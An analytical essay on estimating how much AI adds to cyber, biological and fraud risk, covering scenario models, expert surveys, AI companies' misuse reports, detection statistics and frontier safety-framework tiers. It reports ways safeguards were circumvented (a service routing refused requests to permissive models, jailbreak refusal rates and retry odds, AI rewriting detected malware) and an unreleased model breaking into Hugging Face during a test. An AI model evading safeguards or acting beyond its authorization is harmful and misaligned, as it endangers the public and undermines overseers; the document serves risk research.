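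Real models don't solve tasks in order of difficulty. On BountyBench, the best model that Murray and colleagues knew of had solved the tasks ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st. They added up those ranks to get 113, found that the numbers from 1 to 14 add up to 105, and treated the model as able to do the first 14 tasks. This is a crude conversion, since the model had failed 12 of those 14 and solved three much harder ones. (They also give one task used for the human experts' estimates as both 13th and 16th. If 16th is right, their own rule called for a much easier task, and the human estimates for the AI of 2025 are too high.)

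Some factors have little to do with either test. Murray and colleagues used Cybench to model ransom negotiations because some of its tasks involve cryptography, but admitted that the size of a ransom probably doesn't depend much on either score.

Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts invited took part. In a version of the Delphi method, each expert estimated ten factors at five levels of AI ability, giving a best guess, a plausible range and their confidence in that range. They revised their estimates after an online discussion led by superforecasters. The simulation draws all its factors from one expert at a time, so an expert's general pessimism carries through the whole chain. This partly addresses the problem of related uncertainties that came up with event trees.

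The panel covered only one scenario, ransomware against small companies, because hundreds more estimates would have taken the experts months. For the other eight scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced estimates while playing five invented specialists, such as a network defender and a malware analyst, and one human expert checked for implausible values.

Murray and colleagues used both a human panel and simulated experts to estimate the ransomware scenario. The simulated experts' probabilities were within 6% of the human panel's on average, but their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. For the increase in total harm, the gap could be more than tenfold. If the nine humans were right, the eight simulated scenarios may therefore understate the risk. The five simulated experts also agreed with one another more than the humans did, but this is weak evidence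 of accuracy because one model wrote all their answers.

### What AI adds in the scenarios

Murray and colleagues published the simulated experts' figures for the ransomware scenario. Multiplying the most likely values, as for the baseline, gives the following.

| | Without AI | Best AI of October 2025 | AI that can do the hardest test tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 10 | 12 | 18 |
| Attempts per group a year | 200 | 215 | 250 |
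| Chance of success | 6.4% | 11% | 14% |
| Damage per success | $0.8 million | $0.9 million | $0.9 million |
| Yearly harm | $102 million | $258 million | $590 million |

With the most capable AI, the harm is nearly six times the baseline. The higher chance of success multiplies the harm by 2.2, and the other three factors together multiply it by about 2.6.

The simulation's own most likely totals are lower, at $103 million and $196 million. Like Righetti's median, these values are well below the average, so the first total's closeness to the $102 million baseline does not mean that the AI of 2025 added nothing. The 90% ranges run from $9 million to $1.7 billion for the first total and from $30 million to $2.9 billion for the second.

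In seven of the nine scenarios, the expected harm was higher with the AI of October 2025 than without it. Email invoice fraud had the largest relative increase. Expected harm fell in the other two scenarios, espionage and ransomware against large companies. The simulated experts reasoned that unreliable AI tools could slow down skilled attackers, which is plausible. But the simulated experts also often gave narrower ranges than the baseline had, which Murray and colleagues point to as a second cause, unrelated to attackers.

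Suppose an estimator thinks there are most likely 10 groups, but that there could be as few as 1 or as many as 40. The distribution that Murray and colleagues used for quantities puts the average at (1 + 4 × 10 + 40) / 6, or 13.5. If the estimator keeps the 10 but narrows the range to between 5 and 20, the average falls to 10.8. The same change in all four factors would cut expected harm by nearly 60% without changing any best guess. The two decreases are therefore poor evidence that AI hinders attackers, and some of the seven increases may be too small for the same reason.

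No level of attacker consistently gained more than the others. The models also showed little sign of ransomware groups moving on to larger victims, one of the effects the researchers were looking for. The researchers advise against basing decisions on the exact figures, which they describe as a starting point for criticism, useful at most for comparing risks. Their caution seems right, because using a different year's survey of recovery costs changes the ransomware baseline almost as much as the AI of 2025 does.

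They also concede that they may have missed extreme losses by asking experts for averages and ranges. The 2017 NotPetya attack caused about $10 billion in damage, as much as this ransomware scenario would cause in a century.

### A survey about worms

NotPetya was a worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer by itself. Halstead and Righetti studied worms that destroy or lock data on a large scale. They estimate that WannaCry, another worm from 2017, cost about $1 billion, and that worse versions of either worm could have cost around $100 billion.

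Both worms relied on US National Security Agency tools that a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked in April 2017. Attackers used the tools within two months. Halstead and Righetti infer that the main obstacle is obtaining what they call an elite exploit, an attack tool that takes control of widely used software without the victim doing anything. They asked how much the risk would grow if AI let 25% of moderately skilled hackers develop one by working alone for three months.

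Cybersecurity experts and superforecasters answered a survey run with the Forecasting Research Institute in rounds between July 2025 and January 2026. Each round had 17 to 21 respondents, who assumed by default that anyone could download the AI and that it had no safeguards. The median probability of a worm attack causing at least $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled in the AI scenario. Median expected damage from all such worms rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars a year. A separate model, which multiplied attackers' ability and willingness by the damage from the first major attack, gave an increase of $1 billion to $10 billion a year.

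The respondents had read a draft of the report, which probably pulled their estimates toward the report's own, as in Righetti's survey on epidemics. They disagreed widely about how willing governments would be to release such a worm and how capable mid-level attackers are. With so few people in each round, one or two different answers could have moved a median noticeably.

The expected number of worms depends heavily on how many capable hackers are willing to launch one. If the moderately skilled hackers are the 10,000 to 100,000 actors at OC2, the scenario gives 2,500 to 25,000 of them the ability to build the key tool. If one in 10,000 of those launched a worm each year, there would be an average of 0.25 to 2.5 worms a year. At 0.3 per million, the rate of intent to cause an epidemic that Righetti assigned to biology PhDs, there would be less than one a century.

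Halstead and Righetti argue that the true rate is high because individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, when security was weaker. This is better evidence of intent than anyone has for people wanting to cause epidemics. But many of those worms did not destroy data, and a hacker who enjoys seeing his program spread may not want to wipe hospital records. Criminals who want money also have little reason to cause damage they can't be paid to reverse.

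### When attacks start to pay

Estimating attempts by small adjustments can be wrong because attack numbers can jump once an attack becomes profitable. Suppose a tailored invoice fraud has a one-in-1,000 chance of bringing in $10,000, so an attempt is worth $10 on average. Each attempt takes an hour, and the fraudster values his time at $15 an hour, so he doesn't bother. If AI cuts the work to ten minutes without changing his chance of success, an attempt costs him $2.50, and he may send as many as he can.

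The jump is smaller across a whole population because people value their time differently. If would-be fraudsters' hourly rates were spread evenly between $5 and $25, a quarter of them would already find the slow version worthwhile, and AI would quadruple the number of fraudsters. Researchers can also measure costs directly. Murray and colleagues describe a project that used records of more than 12,000 incidents to identify the most expensive steps of typical attacks and estimate how much AI reduces their cost.

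Profit alone doesn't determine how many people take up cybercrime. In the ransomware scenario, each gang member makes perhaps $150,000 a year, against about $30,000 for a cybersecurity professional in Russia, yet the model has only ten such gangs. Some of the human experts said that the main barrier was being accepted by a ransomware service, and that LockBit had required a deposit of one bitcoin. AI can't give newcomers a criminal reputation, but other experts expected them to start on their own with old ransomware code. The objection to relying on profit is strongest for attacks that hardly anyone attempts now. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method works poorly for these attacks, since multiplying a baseline of zero always gives zero.

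### Defenders and slow adopters

SaferAI leaves new defenses out of its models because it thinks attackers will probably adopt AI faster than defenders. Its results are best read as estimates of the harm if defenses stayed the same. These estimates are too high if companies use AI to find and fix flaws first, although a fix protects only those who install it. According to a British government report that Murray and colleagues cite, about 10% of devices may still lack a patch four months after its release.

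Four months was also the head start for vetted defenders in Halstead and Righetti's survey. The median expert and the median superforecaster both thought that either this head start or keeping the model private with safeguards would reduce the risk from worms compared with immediate open release. Several respondents doubted that four months was long enough, and respondents expected safeguards to stop mainly the less skilled attackers.

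Criminals may also be slow to adopt AI, as Lukošiūtė and Swanda suggested for phishing. SaferAI's estimates assume that every attacker in a scenario makes full use of it. If only a share *α* of them does, the expected harm is roughly

$$H = (1-\alpha)\,H_{\text{without AI}} + \alpha\,H_{\text{with AI}}$$

With 10% adoption, ransomware harm would rise from $102 million to about $118 million instead of $258 million. Nobody could detect an increase that small in the records, because the average ransom payment reported by Sophos rose 2.6-fold in one year and halved in another.

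The FBI's figures for losses from business email compromise are steadier, at about $2.7 billion in 2022, $2.9 billion in 2023 and $2.8 billion in 2024. SaferAI's models give the largest increase for this crime. The flat losses are equally consistent with slow adoption of AI and with AI having a small effect, and all three years came before the AI that the models assume.

Evidence from 2026 weakens one explanation for slow adoption, that the tools aren't good enough. Halstead and Righetti report that AI's ability to develop exploits improved dramatically that year with Anthropic's Claude Mythos. The median superforecaster in their survey had expected AI to reach the elite-exploit threshold in 2029, and the median expert in 2031. Both dates now look too late. But when they wrote, Anthropic had not publicly released a version of Mythos without strong cybersecurity safeguards, so most criminals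 could not have adopted it. This matters for forecasting because slow adopters catch up gradually, while limits on access could end the day someone releases an equally capable open-weight model. AI companies have reported cases of criminals using their models, but we can't tell from these cases what share of criminals do.

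## What AI companies' misuse reports show about attackers

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes several dozen operations that the company shut down between December 2025 and August 2026. They involved hacking, propaganda, surveillance, fraud, weapons engineering, risky biology and the copying of Anthropic's models. The company chose the most notable and novel cases it found, and warns that they "aren't typical misuse". So the report is good evidence that certain kinds of attacker exist, but not of how common each kind is.

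### Who got caught

| Who | Apparent skill | Aim | What AI did for them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage group linked to the Russian state | High | Ukrainian and European military and diplomatic secrets | Ran much of the operation and rewrote tools that security software had detected |
| Chinese-speaking group that included two undergraduates | Trained, partly still studying | Espionage against about 50 organizations | Looked for software flaws while the members were away |
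| Criminals linked to the extortion gang ShinyHunters | Mixed | Money | Did nearly all the work in one theft of data from about 200 organizations |
| One French-speaking activist | Unclear | Exposing members of a political movement | Helped one person attack 42 targets |
| One consultant in Mali | Unclear | Phone surveillance for the state | Did most of the engineering |
| Chinese app studio | Professional developers | Money from fake dating apps | Played 4,700 invented people who chatted with at least 25,000 users in two weeks |
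| Weapons engineers in Yemen | Experienced with hardware | Guided rockets and missiles | Took the place of software engineers, though a test launch apparently failed |
| Working scientists, most with state ties | Expert | Research on viruses and toxins, ultimate purpose unknown | Ranged from clerical help to drafting a whole grant application in about an hour |

Skill is the hardest attacker trait to determine. Anthropic has to infer it from what people type and what their tools do, which gets harder as the AI does more of the work. The company concludes that the main difference between state hackers and everyone else is now intent rather than sophistication. If so, models that sort attackers by skill will no longer separate these groups well. But the report features people who achieved a lot, and it would be unlikely to include a beginner who asked for help and failed.

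The activist got inside at least 14 of the 42 targets, or a third. This rate is probably too high to use as a typical chance of success because, as in the CBRN database, failures are missing from the data.

Anthropic also tries to judge uplift in terms of speed, scale and depth. It says that several of these campaigns would have needed teams of skilled people a year earlier. That is plausible, but the report has no comparison group of similar attackers without AI, so it lacks the baseline that an uplift estimate needs. Its economic argument is more useful. The attacks were of familiar kinds, and AI mainly reduced the labor they took while leaving the possible payoff about the same. If each attempt takes less labor, attackers should make more of them, as in the invoice-fraud example.

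More output doesn't always mean more harm. A French advertising agency used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages on some 70 fake news sites, and most of those that Anthropic identified drew little response. Anthropic rated eight of its nine propaganda cases on a six-step scale of reach. The highest rating was a four, for an operation that already had a radio station to broadcast its material. (Anthropic stopped some of the others before they could build an audience, so their low ratings partly reflect its own intervention.)

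OpenAI's cases give a different impression. *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that OpenAI had disrupted more than 40 networks since February 2024, and that attackers were mostly adding AI to their existing methods. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) includes scammers who used ChatGPT to write more engaging messages. Two later OpenAI reports are about propaganda. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) covers two groups of accounts that probably came from China, and *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers a group that promoted a self-described "expert community" based in Israel. According to Anthropic, Google published a tracker in 2026 on attempts to copy AI models. Someone who read only one company's latest report could conclude that most attackers are hackers, propagandists or rival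 AI developers, depending on the company. The companies' choices about what to investigate and publish could explain much of the difference.

### Millions of bans and no denominator

To estimate an intent rate from misuse cases, a modeler needs to know how many people the company was monitoring. Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, but not how many users it has or how many bans were for each kind of harm. So nobody can use its figures to calculate, say, the number of fraudsters per million users.

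The number of banned accounts has also grown too fast to be a count of attackers. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 banned accounts for the first half of 2025, and Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million for the second half. In its July update, Anthropic (2026) reported 11.4 million for the first half of 2026, more than 16 times as many as a year earlier. For early 2025, Anthropic mentioned only breaches of its usage policy as grounds for bans, while for the later periods it also mentioned breaches of its terms of service and use from unsupported countries. That change could explain part of the first increase but not the much larger second one, since the stated grounds were the same for late 2025 and early 2026.

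Fake accounts are a likelier explanation. Companies resell access to Claude in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it, and they register accounts in bulk to replace those that are banned. Anthropic says Alibaba used one pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts to copy Claude's reasoning. One man in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to produce fake news. Counting accounts can also underestimate the number of users, because a single account in one of the biology cases served more than a dozen unrelated customers of a reseller.

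Appeals are weak evidence of how many bans were mistaken, because an innocent user may not bother to appeal, while a reseller with thousands of accounts may appeal routinely. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026 and reversed 42,000 bans, which is 11% of the appeals but only 0.4% of the bans.

### Patterns that detection can create

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) analyzed 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and scored each for risk from 0 to 100. The share with at least a medium score rose from about 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

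Guru and colleagues mainly read this as a sign that attackers became more dangerous, though they acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. The share of riskier attackers can also rise when less dangerous ones leave. If 100 riskier and 200 low-risk attackers used Claude in the first half, and 121 of the low-risk ones then moved to another company's model, the riskier share would rise from 33% to 56% even though no attacker had become more dangerous. The score also isn't a measure of damage, since only 30 of its 100 points are for actual or potential impact.

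Guru and colleagues also found that an attacker's technical skill was a poor guide to the rest of the risk score. The correlation was 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation. This agrees with Murray and colleagues' finding that no level of attacker consistently gained more from AI than the others. However, Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts because they knew enough about what the users had done, rather than at random, and that kind of selection can hide a strong relationship.

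Suppose 1,000 people misuse a model. Of the 100 skilled ones, half do serious harm, and of the 900 unskilled ones, a tenth do. The company catches everyone who is skilled or does serious harm, because both attract attention, but only one in ten of the remaining 810. Its records then contain 100 skilled people, of whom 50% did serious harm, and 171 unskilled people, of whom 53% did. Skill appears not to matter in these records, although among all 1,000 people the skilled were five times as likely to do serious harm. Anthropic's real detection is surely less tidy. But a modeler who assumed that the weak correlation in the records held for all attackers might give every class of attacker the same chance of success and badly misestimate the total harm.

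### Asking a dangerous question and meaning harm

The aim of hacking or fraud is usually clear from the act, but the aim of biology research is harder to judge. Anthropic says it does not assert that the scientists in its five biology cases intended harm. Some were studying how viruses adapt or evade the immune system, which matters for vaccines as well as for weapons. The scientists had broken Anthropic's rules by using Claude from countries where it isn't available, and some had disguised what they were working on. But a scientist with no harmful aim might do the same to get around a ban on their country or a filter that blocks legitimate work.

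When very few users mean harm, even a good filter will mostly flag harmless ones. Suppose a million people ask a chatbot about biology and ten of them want to make a weapon. A filter that catches nine of those ten and wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users will flag about 1,009 people, fewer than 1% of whom mean harm. Counting every flagged user as an attacker would overestimate the number of attackers about a hundredfold.

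Anthropic adds that people who openly state malicious intent are often less sophisticated, because more capable ones know how to make their requests look harmless. The confirmed cases will therefore underrepresent skilled attackers. This matters for estimates of mass-casualty attacks, where Righetti's experts thought skill and intent were positively correlated. If they were right, the people the companies are most likely to miss would account for most of the risk.

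In a 30-day search of activity linked to hostile states' institutions, Anthropic found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science and some with notable potential for misuse. This count is the closest thing in the report to a base rate, and it is useful because it includes harmless cases, but Anthropic doesn't say how many of the 35 were worrying. It also concerns governments' scientists, whom Righetti's model leaves out. None of the report's five biology cases involves a lone person trying to start an epidemic, but Anthropic presents them only as examples, so we can't conclude that it found no such person.

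David Stiefel, a biosecurity specialist, wrote in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *People Are Trying to Misuse AI. That's Exactly Why Safeguards Matter* that people should neither dismiss the report nor overreact to it, and that there is now "clear evidence" that some actors will try to misuse AI. The evidence is clear for the hackers and fraudsters. For biology, the evidence is that scientists with access to dangerous material want to use American models and will break rules to do so. That is concerning, but it isn't evidence that they want to hurt anyone.

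### Attackers beyond the companies' view

A company can't see what people do with an open-weight model on their own computers. Some of Anthropic's cases show attackers moving toward tools the company can't monitor. The surveillance system in Mali runs on local models, so it kept working after Anthropic banned its builder. The Yemeni engineers had made simulation tools that don't need Claude, and a Chinese defense researcher ran his own model alongside Claude.

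Others move between companies. One service for virologists automatically sent more permissive models the requests that Claude would refuse, and its developer wrote a test that failed if such a request reached Claude. Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026, but the operator was back within days. Such displacement means that a fall in one company's detected misuse could reflect better safeguards, a move to a competitor or both. Apart from one attempt at copying, none of the cases in the report involved Anthropic's most capable models, Fable and Mythos. This is only partly reassuring, because their safeguards may have stopped people or sent them elsewhere.

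Company records also leave out people who never tried. Someone who considers asking a chatbot for help with a crime, but decides against it because the company might tell the police, leaves no record. Such people might act if they had a model that nobody monitored. A company's records describe attackers under the current release conditions, and can't show how many more there would be if anyone could download the same model.

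### Estimating how many escaped

Researchers in other fields use capture-recapture to estimate the size of hidden populations. Ecologists catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then count how many fish in a second catch are marked. Health researchers use overlapping lists, such as clinic and police records, in a similar way to estimate how many people inject drugs.

Suppose two independent detectors search the same accounts for fraud. The first flags 60 accounts and the second flags 40, with 12 in common. The first detector therefore found 12 of the second one's 40, or 30%. If it also finds 30% of all fraudulent accounts, its 60 imply a total of 200:

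$$N \approx \frac{n_1 \times n_2}{m} = \frac{60 \times 40}{12} = 200$$

Here *n* is the number of accounts each detector flags and *m* is the number both flag. Together the detectors flagged 88 different accounts, so about 112 went undetected. Because the overlap is only 12 accounts, sampling error alone means the true total could be anywhere from roughly 140 to 300.

The formula assumes that every account is equally easy to catch, but attackers who hide are harder to catch. Suppose one detector catches 40% of 100 careless fraudsters and 2% of 1,000 careful ones, while the other catches 30% and 1%. The detectors would again flag 60 and 40 accounts, with about 12 in common, nearly all belonging to careless fraudsters. The estimate would still be 200, but the true number is 1,100. Adding more detectors would help statisticians correct for some of this error, but it could not reveal people whom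 every detector misses.

The detectors must also work independently. If investigators look mainly at accounts that an automated filter has already flagged, the overlap will be too large. An overlap of 30 would lower the estimate to 80. Banning people creates the opposite error, because their accounts disappear before the second detector can find them. If that cut the overlap to three, the estimate would rise to 800. A company could avoid this by running both detectors on the same stored records before it bans anyone, though it would still have to work out which accounts belong to the same person.

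Anthropic has the data for a rough estimate of this kind, but neither of its two reports includes one. Automated safeguards and human investigators each found some of the accounts that Guru and colleagues studied, but they don't report how many accounts both found. Even a poor estimate might be worth publishing as a lower limit if bans and duplicate accounts haven't pushed it up, because uneven detection usually makes the result too low.

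### MI5's warning and nine predictions

Security services see some of the people whom AI companies miss. In October 2026, Ken McCallum, head of Britain's domestic security service MI5, said the agency had caught potential attackers using AI to try to improve their reconnaissance and methods (Reuters, *Factbox-MI5 chief lists Iran, Russia, AI and terrorists among threats to UK*, 2026). His greatest worry about misuse was that terrorists would develop biological weapons.

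McCallum had given a similar warning about reconnaissance a year earlier, KRDO reported. He said would-be terrorists were already trying to use AI for it, as well as for propaganda and weapons research, but he cautioned against "hype and scaremongering". Neither report of his speeches includes the number of plots or whether AI made any of them more dangerous, so the two statements can't show a trend. Trials may eventually provide some of this information. A forecaster could turn the warning into a testable claim, for example that by the end of 2028 a British court will convict someone of planning a terrorist attack in which AI helped choose the target.

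*AI Poses Grave National Security Risks, Says MI5 Head* (Khanna, 2026) reports that McCallum also announced an AI Threat Assessment Centre. The centre could in principle compare MI5's suspects with the companies' banned users. Informers and surveillance find people in very different ways from a chatbot's filters, so these two lists would be more independent than lists from two filters at one company. They wouldn't be fully independent, because Anthropic passes information about some of its cases to the authorities.

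Two days after the speech, Harvard's Belfer Center published *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event* (Casper, Kamachee and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how mistakes by AI developers, distributors and governments could contribute to a cyber, biological or chemical attack, and ends with nine falsifiable predictions about how the first major AI-enabled attack may occur.

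Predictions about how an attack will happen can be scored only after one occurs, and they don't provide the yearly frequency needed to estimate expected harm. Scorers will also have to agree on what counts as "major" and "AI-enabled", or they could end up in the same argument as those who judged the 2008 forecast about weapons of mass destruction. If the attacker uses an open-weight model and destroys his computer, investigators might never find out how much the AI helped. Since all nine predictions concern a single event, several could come true because of one good guess about the kind of attack. Forecasters also deserve little credit for predicting what is true of most attacks, such as a male attacker. It would help if other people wrote down their own probabilities for the nine predictions now, for comparison.

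## How AI companies' risk tiers describe the attacker

An AI company has to choose safeguards for a new model before seeing who misuses it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind base that choice largely on the risk tiers in their published safety frameworks. Most of their tiers for biological weapons and cyberattacks are capability thresholds, but each threshold depends on an assumption about who is using the model, because help that is useless to an expert may be decisive for a beginner.

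Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, its fifth version that year. In May 2026, OpenAI restated the tiers of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to comply with Californian and European rules. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) dates from April.

| Tier | Skill | Resources | Intent | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
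| Anthropic, known chemical or biological weapons | Basic technical background, such as a science degree | Individuals or groups, no budget given | Not described | "Catastrophic damages" |
| Anthropic, novel chemical or biological weapons | Recent PhDs from top programs | Millions of dollars | Not described | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse |
| OpenAI, biological and chemical, High | "Novice" with a basic relevant technical background | Not described | Terrorism | More frequent attacks with known agents |
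| OpenAI, biological and chemical, Critical | Expert, or none if the model does the work | Not described | Not described | Possibly millions of deaths |
| OpenAI, cyber, High | Not described | "Small organizations" (2026 document only) | Malicious | More and larger cyberattacks |
| OpenAI, cyber, Critical | Not described | Possibly one actor alone | Not described | Catastrophe through military or industrial systems |
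| Google DeepMind, biological and other unconventional weapons | Not described | "Low to medium resourced" | Not described | Severe |
| Google DeepMind, cyber | Not described | Not described | Not described | "Additional expected harm at severe scale" |

None of the eight tiers includes a number of attackers or an intent rate. Anthropic gives one headcount, in a footnote to its higher tier, but it refers to the "hundreds" of leading specialists worldwide whom an attacker would otherwise have to recruit.

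### Novices, experts and well-funded teams

OpenAI's "novice" and Anthropic's person with a "basic technical background" could be populations of very different sizes, although the descriptions sound alike. Anthropic's example is an undergraduate degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics. Righetti estimated that 20 million such graduates have the means to attempt a biological attack, and his intent rate implies 0.6 serious attempts a year among them. OpenAI requires a *relevant* background. If only one graduate in ten has a relevant degree and the intent rate is the same, there would be 0.06 attempts a year. A model could reach both tiers on the same test results even though the number of people it might help differed tenfold between them.

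OpenAI comes closest to giving an intent rate when it describes the danger at its High tier as an increased "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks. It doesn't estimate the present frequency, so readers can't tell how large an increase it means.

Anthropic has changed how it describes the attacker in its higher tier. In March 2025 it added a threshold for models that could substantially help "moderately resourced state programs". The current tier concerns a well-resourced team, such as one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs. Anthropic says it wants to focus on teams that would be realistic for actual attackers, and that it revised this threshold in May to track the threat better (Anthropic, 2026).

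The model reaches the tier if it can replace the scarce specialist, which is a claim about a bottleneck. Suppose a team can discreetly approach five specialists, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of agreeing to help. The team has about a 0.5% chance of finding one, and a model that could do the specialist's job would raise this to 100%. If there are 100 such teams in the world, the average number that get past this step rises from 0.5 to 100. If there are two, it rises from 0.01 to two. The threshold is the same in both cases, but the second world has far fewer attackers to worry about. (One team might still be enough for a catastrophe, which is presumably why Anthropic doesn't wait for a count.)

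A model reaches OpenAI's Critical tier for biology if it can either help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the engineering or synthesis itself, using connected equipment. In the second case, skill would hardly matter, and the attacker population would depend on who could get the equipment and the model. Money and access would be the natural ways to divide that population, but the tier covers neither.

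Google DeepMind's phrase "low to medium resourced" describes attackers' resources but not their skill, so a poor virologist and a poor beginner both fit it. The 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* defines its critical levels as the minimal capabilities a model needs to cause severe harm, but that minimum depends on who is using the model. A virologist might need help with one step and a beginner with all of them, so a model could help the virologist cause severe harm before it reaches a level set for beginners.

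### Cyber tiers and the size of the harm

Anthropic's policy has no risk tier for cyberattacks. Anterola and colleagues note that the 2025 version listed cyberattacks as a possible threshold but postponed the details, and that the February 2026 rewrite dropped the category. Anthropic still tests its models for cyber abilities, but under the policy no test result requires a particular safeguard.

OpenAI's High cyber tier covers a model that removes bottlenecks to large-scale hacking, for example by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. This definition describes the target in more detail than the attacker. The 2026 document adds that the attackers it helps are "small organizations", which would include the ten-person ransomware gangs in SaferAI's model but perhaps not the lone hackers who might release a worm.

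Anterola and colleagues classify Google DeepMind's cyber level as based on outcomes and OpenAI's as based on capability. A model that was very good at hacking but available to few people could therefore reach OpenAI's High tier without reaching Google DeepMind's level. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to expected harm, but the company doesn't define "severe" numerically, so even an outsider who knew exactly how much harm a model would add couldn't tell whether it had reached the level.

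OpenAI gives numbers for harm, but they differ between its two documents. In the Preparedness Framework, harm is severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. The 2026 document includes risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses from a single incident. The biological tiers have almost the same wording in both documents. If OpenAI had derived the tiers from an amount of harm, lowering that amount a hundredfold should have changed them.

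The companies also use different baselines. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools of 2021, and Anthropic measures help to its well-resourced team against a world with only the AI models of 2023. A fixed baseline shows how small improvements add up. If five successive models each raise an attacker's chance of success by half, the fifth makes success 7.6 times as likely as it was originally, but comparing it with the fourth would show only a 50% increase. However, a fixed baseline doesn't show how much harm a company would prevent by withholding its model, since attackers may already have similar help from a competitor.

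### The tiers in use in 2026

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 said it was hard to be confident whether a model passes the lower biological threshold. The threshold's wording makes this understandable. A model passes if it can "significantly help" people with basic backgrounds to make or obtain a weapon *and* deploy it. Laboratory trials with novices cover only part of making or obtaining a weapon and no part of deploying it. "Significantly" could mean anything from slightly improving their chance of success to making it nearly certain.

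Anthropic later treated Claude Opus 5.5 as reaching this threshold, but judged that Claude Mythos 5.2, a later model, had not crossed the higher one. The two judgments are compatible because they concern different attackers. A model can teach graduates well and still be unable to replace one of a few hundred specialists. Neither judgment requires an estimate of how many graduates or well-funded teams want such a weapon.

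When a model reaches the lower tier, Anthropic applies its ASL-3 protections, which include filters on dangerous requests, access controls and security measures. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists these among the protections that Anthropic promises for both biological tiers, whatever its competitors do. At the higher tier, Anthropic will apply protections at least as strong to more kinds of use. It recommends a stricter standard for the whole industry, under which even well-funded attackers should be unlikely to reliably get around a model's safeguards or steal the model. That would probably require security at roughly RAND's level SL4, meant to withstand most operations by attackers at about OC4, or 100 specialists with state support. So Anthropic assumes that the attacker at the higher tier has millions of dollars, but the minimum protection it guarantees there is the one it designed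 for the lower tier.

Anthropic did consider the number of attackers when it revised its security standard in May 2025. It excluded sophisticated insiders from the people ASL-3 security must stop, partly because few employees could steal a model and the main biological danger came from large numbers of users getting access to an unguarded one. It thought a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on nearly any request, was more likely than insider theft to give that many people access. But a small number of thieves doesn't limit the number of users, because one employee who published a stolen model could give everyone access to it.

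GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical cyber tier. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on August 7, said that the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the tier, based on tests and expert assessments. OpenAI's framework called for halting development until the company had specified adequate safeguards. OpenAI paused only the Astra work that did not meet stricter security controls. By September 1, it had concluded that the model met the threshold, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Its *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on September 3.

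OpenAI based the decision on what Astra could do. The model scored 100% on a test of developing attacks from known software flaws, and in expert-led tests it found previously unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system. OpenAI named two dangers, malicious users and the model acting without authorization, but gave no estimate of how many malicious users there were or what they might do with the model.

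OpenAI took attackers into account more when it set the release conditions. It limited Astra's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers at first and planned to give defenders wider access later. It also made the model refuse a broader range of requests from accounts it rated as higher risk. In tests of attempts to get around the safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model.

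How much that improvement helps depends on how often attackers try again. If every attempt were independent, someone who tried once would succeed 8.5% of the time with Astra and 41% with Sol. Someone who tried ten times would succeed at least once 59% of the time with Astra and 99.5% with Sol. The improvement would therefore cut the first attacker's chance by about four-fifths but the second's by less than half. Real attempts aren't independent, and OpenAI has other filters and can ban people before their tenth try, so these figures don't estimate Astra's actual security. But any estimate of the safeguard's value would need to account for repeated attempts.

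OpenAI now plans to change its framework. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company thinks the framework no longer fits the systems it is building. During a test, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes new monitoring, alignment and security measures for training. These measures mainly address what a model might do on its own, so the revised framework may not describe human attackers more precisely.

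Google DeepMind has been adding risk levels below its critical ones. Google DeepMind (2025), a post that the company updated in April 2026, introduced these "tracked" levels in certain domains. *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* (Rijo, 2026) reported in September that unconventional weapons and misalignment now had tracked levels. A week later, Google withheld its most powerful model, Gemini 4 Argon, from the public for the time being, according to *Google restricts access to new AI model over safety concerns* (Digital Journal, 2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers the tracked and critical levels, as well as a trusted-access program. Like OpenAI, Google controlled who could use the model as well as what it would do for them.

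### What laws and official guidance ask about attackers

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define catastrophic harm as death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 concerns a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to such harm, without specifying a probability. Its test for weapons is whether the model gave expert-level assistance, regardless of whether the recipient was a novice or a professor.

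SB 53 treats cyberattacks differently, counting them only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. A criminal who closely directs an AI through an attack may therefore fall outside this part of the definition. The harm must also come from a single incident. In SaferAI's ransomware scenario, the most capable AI raises yearly harm to $590 million, but each victim loses less than $1 million. Thousands of such attacks could exceed $1 billion in total without any of them meeting the definition. A worm like NotPetya, which caused $10 billion in damage, would be large enough, but it would still count only if the model acted without meaningful human oversight.

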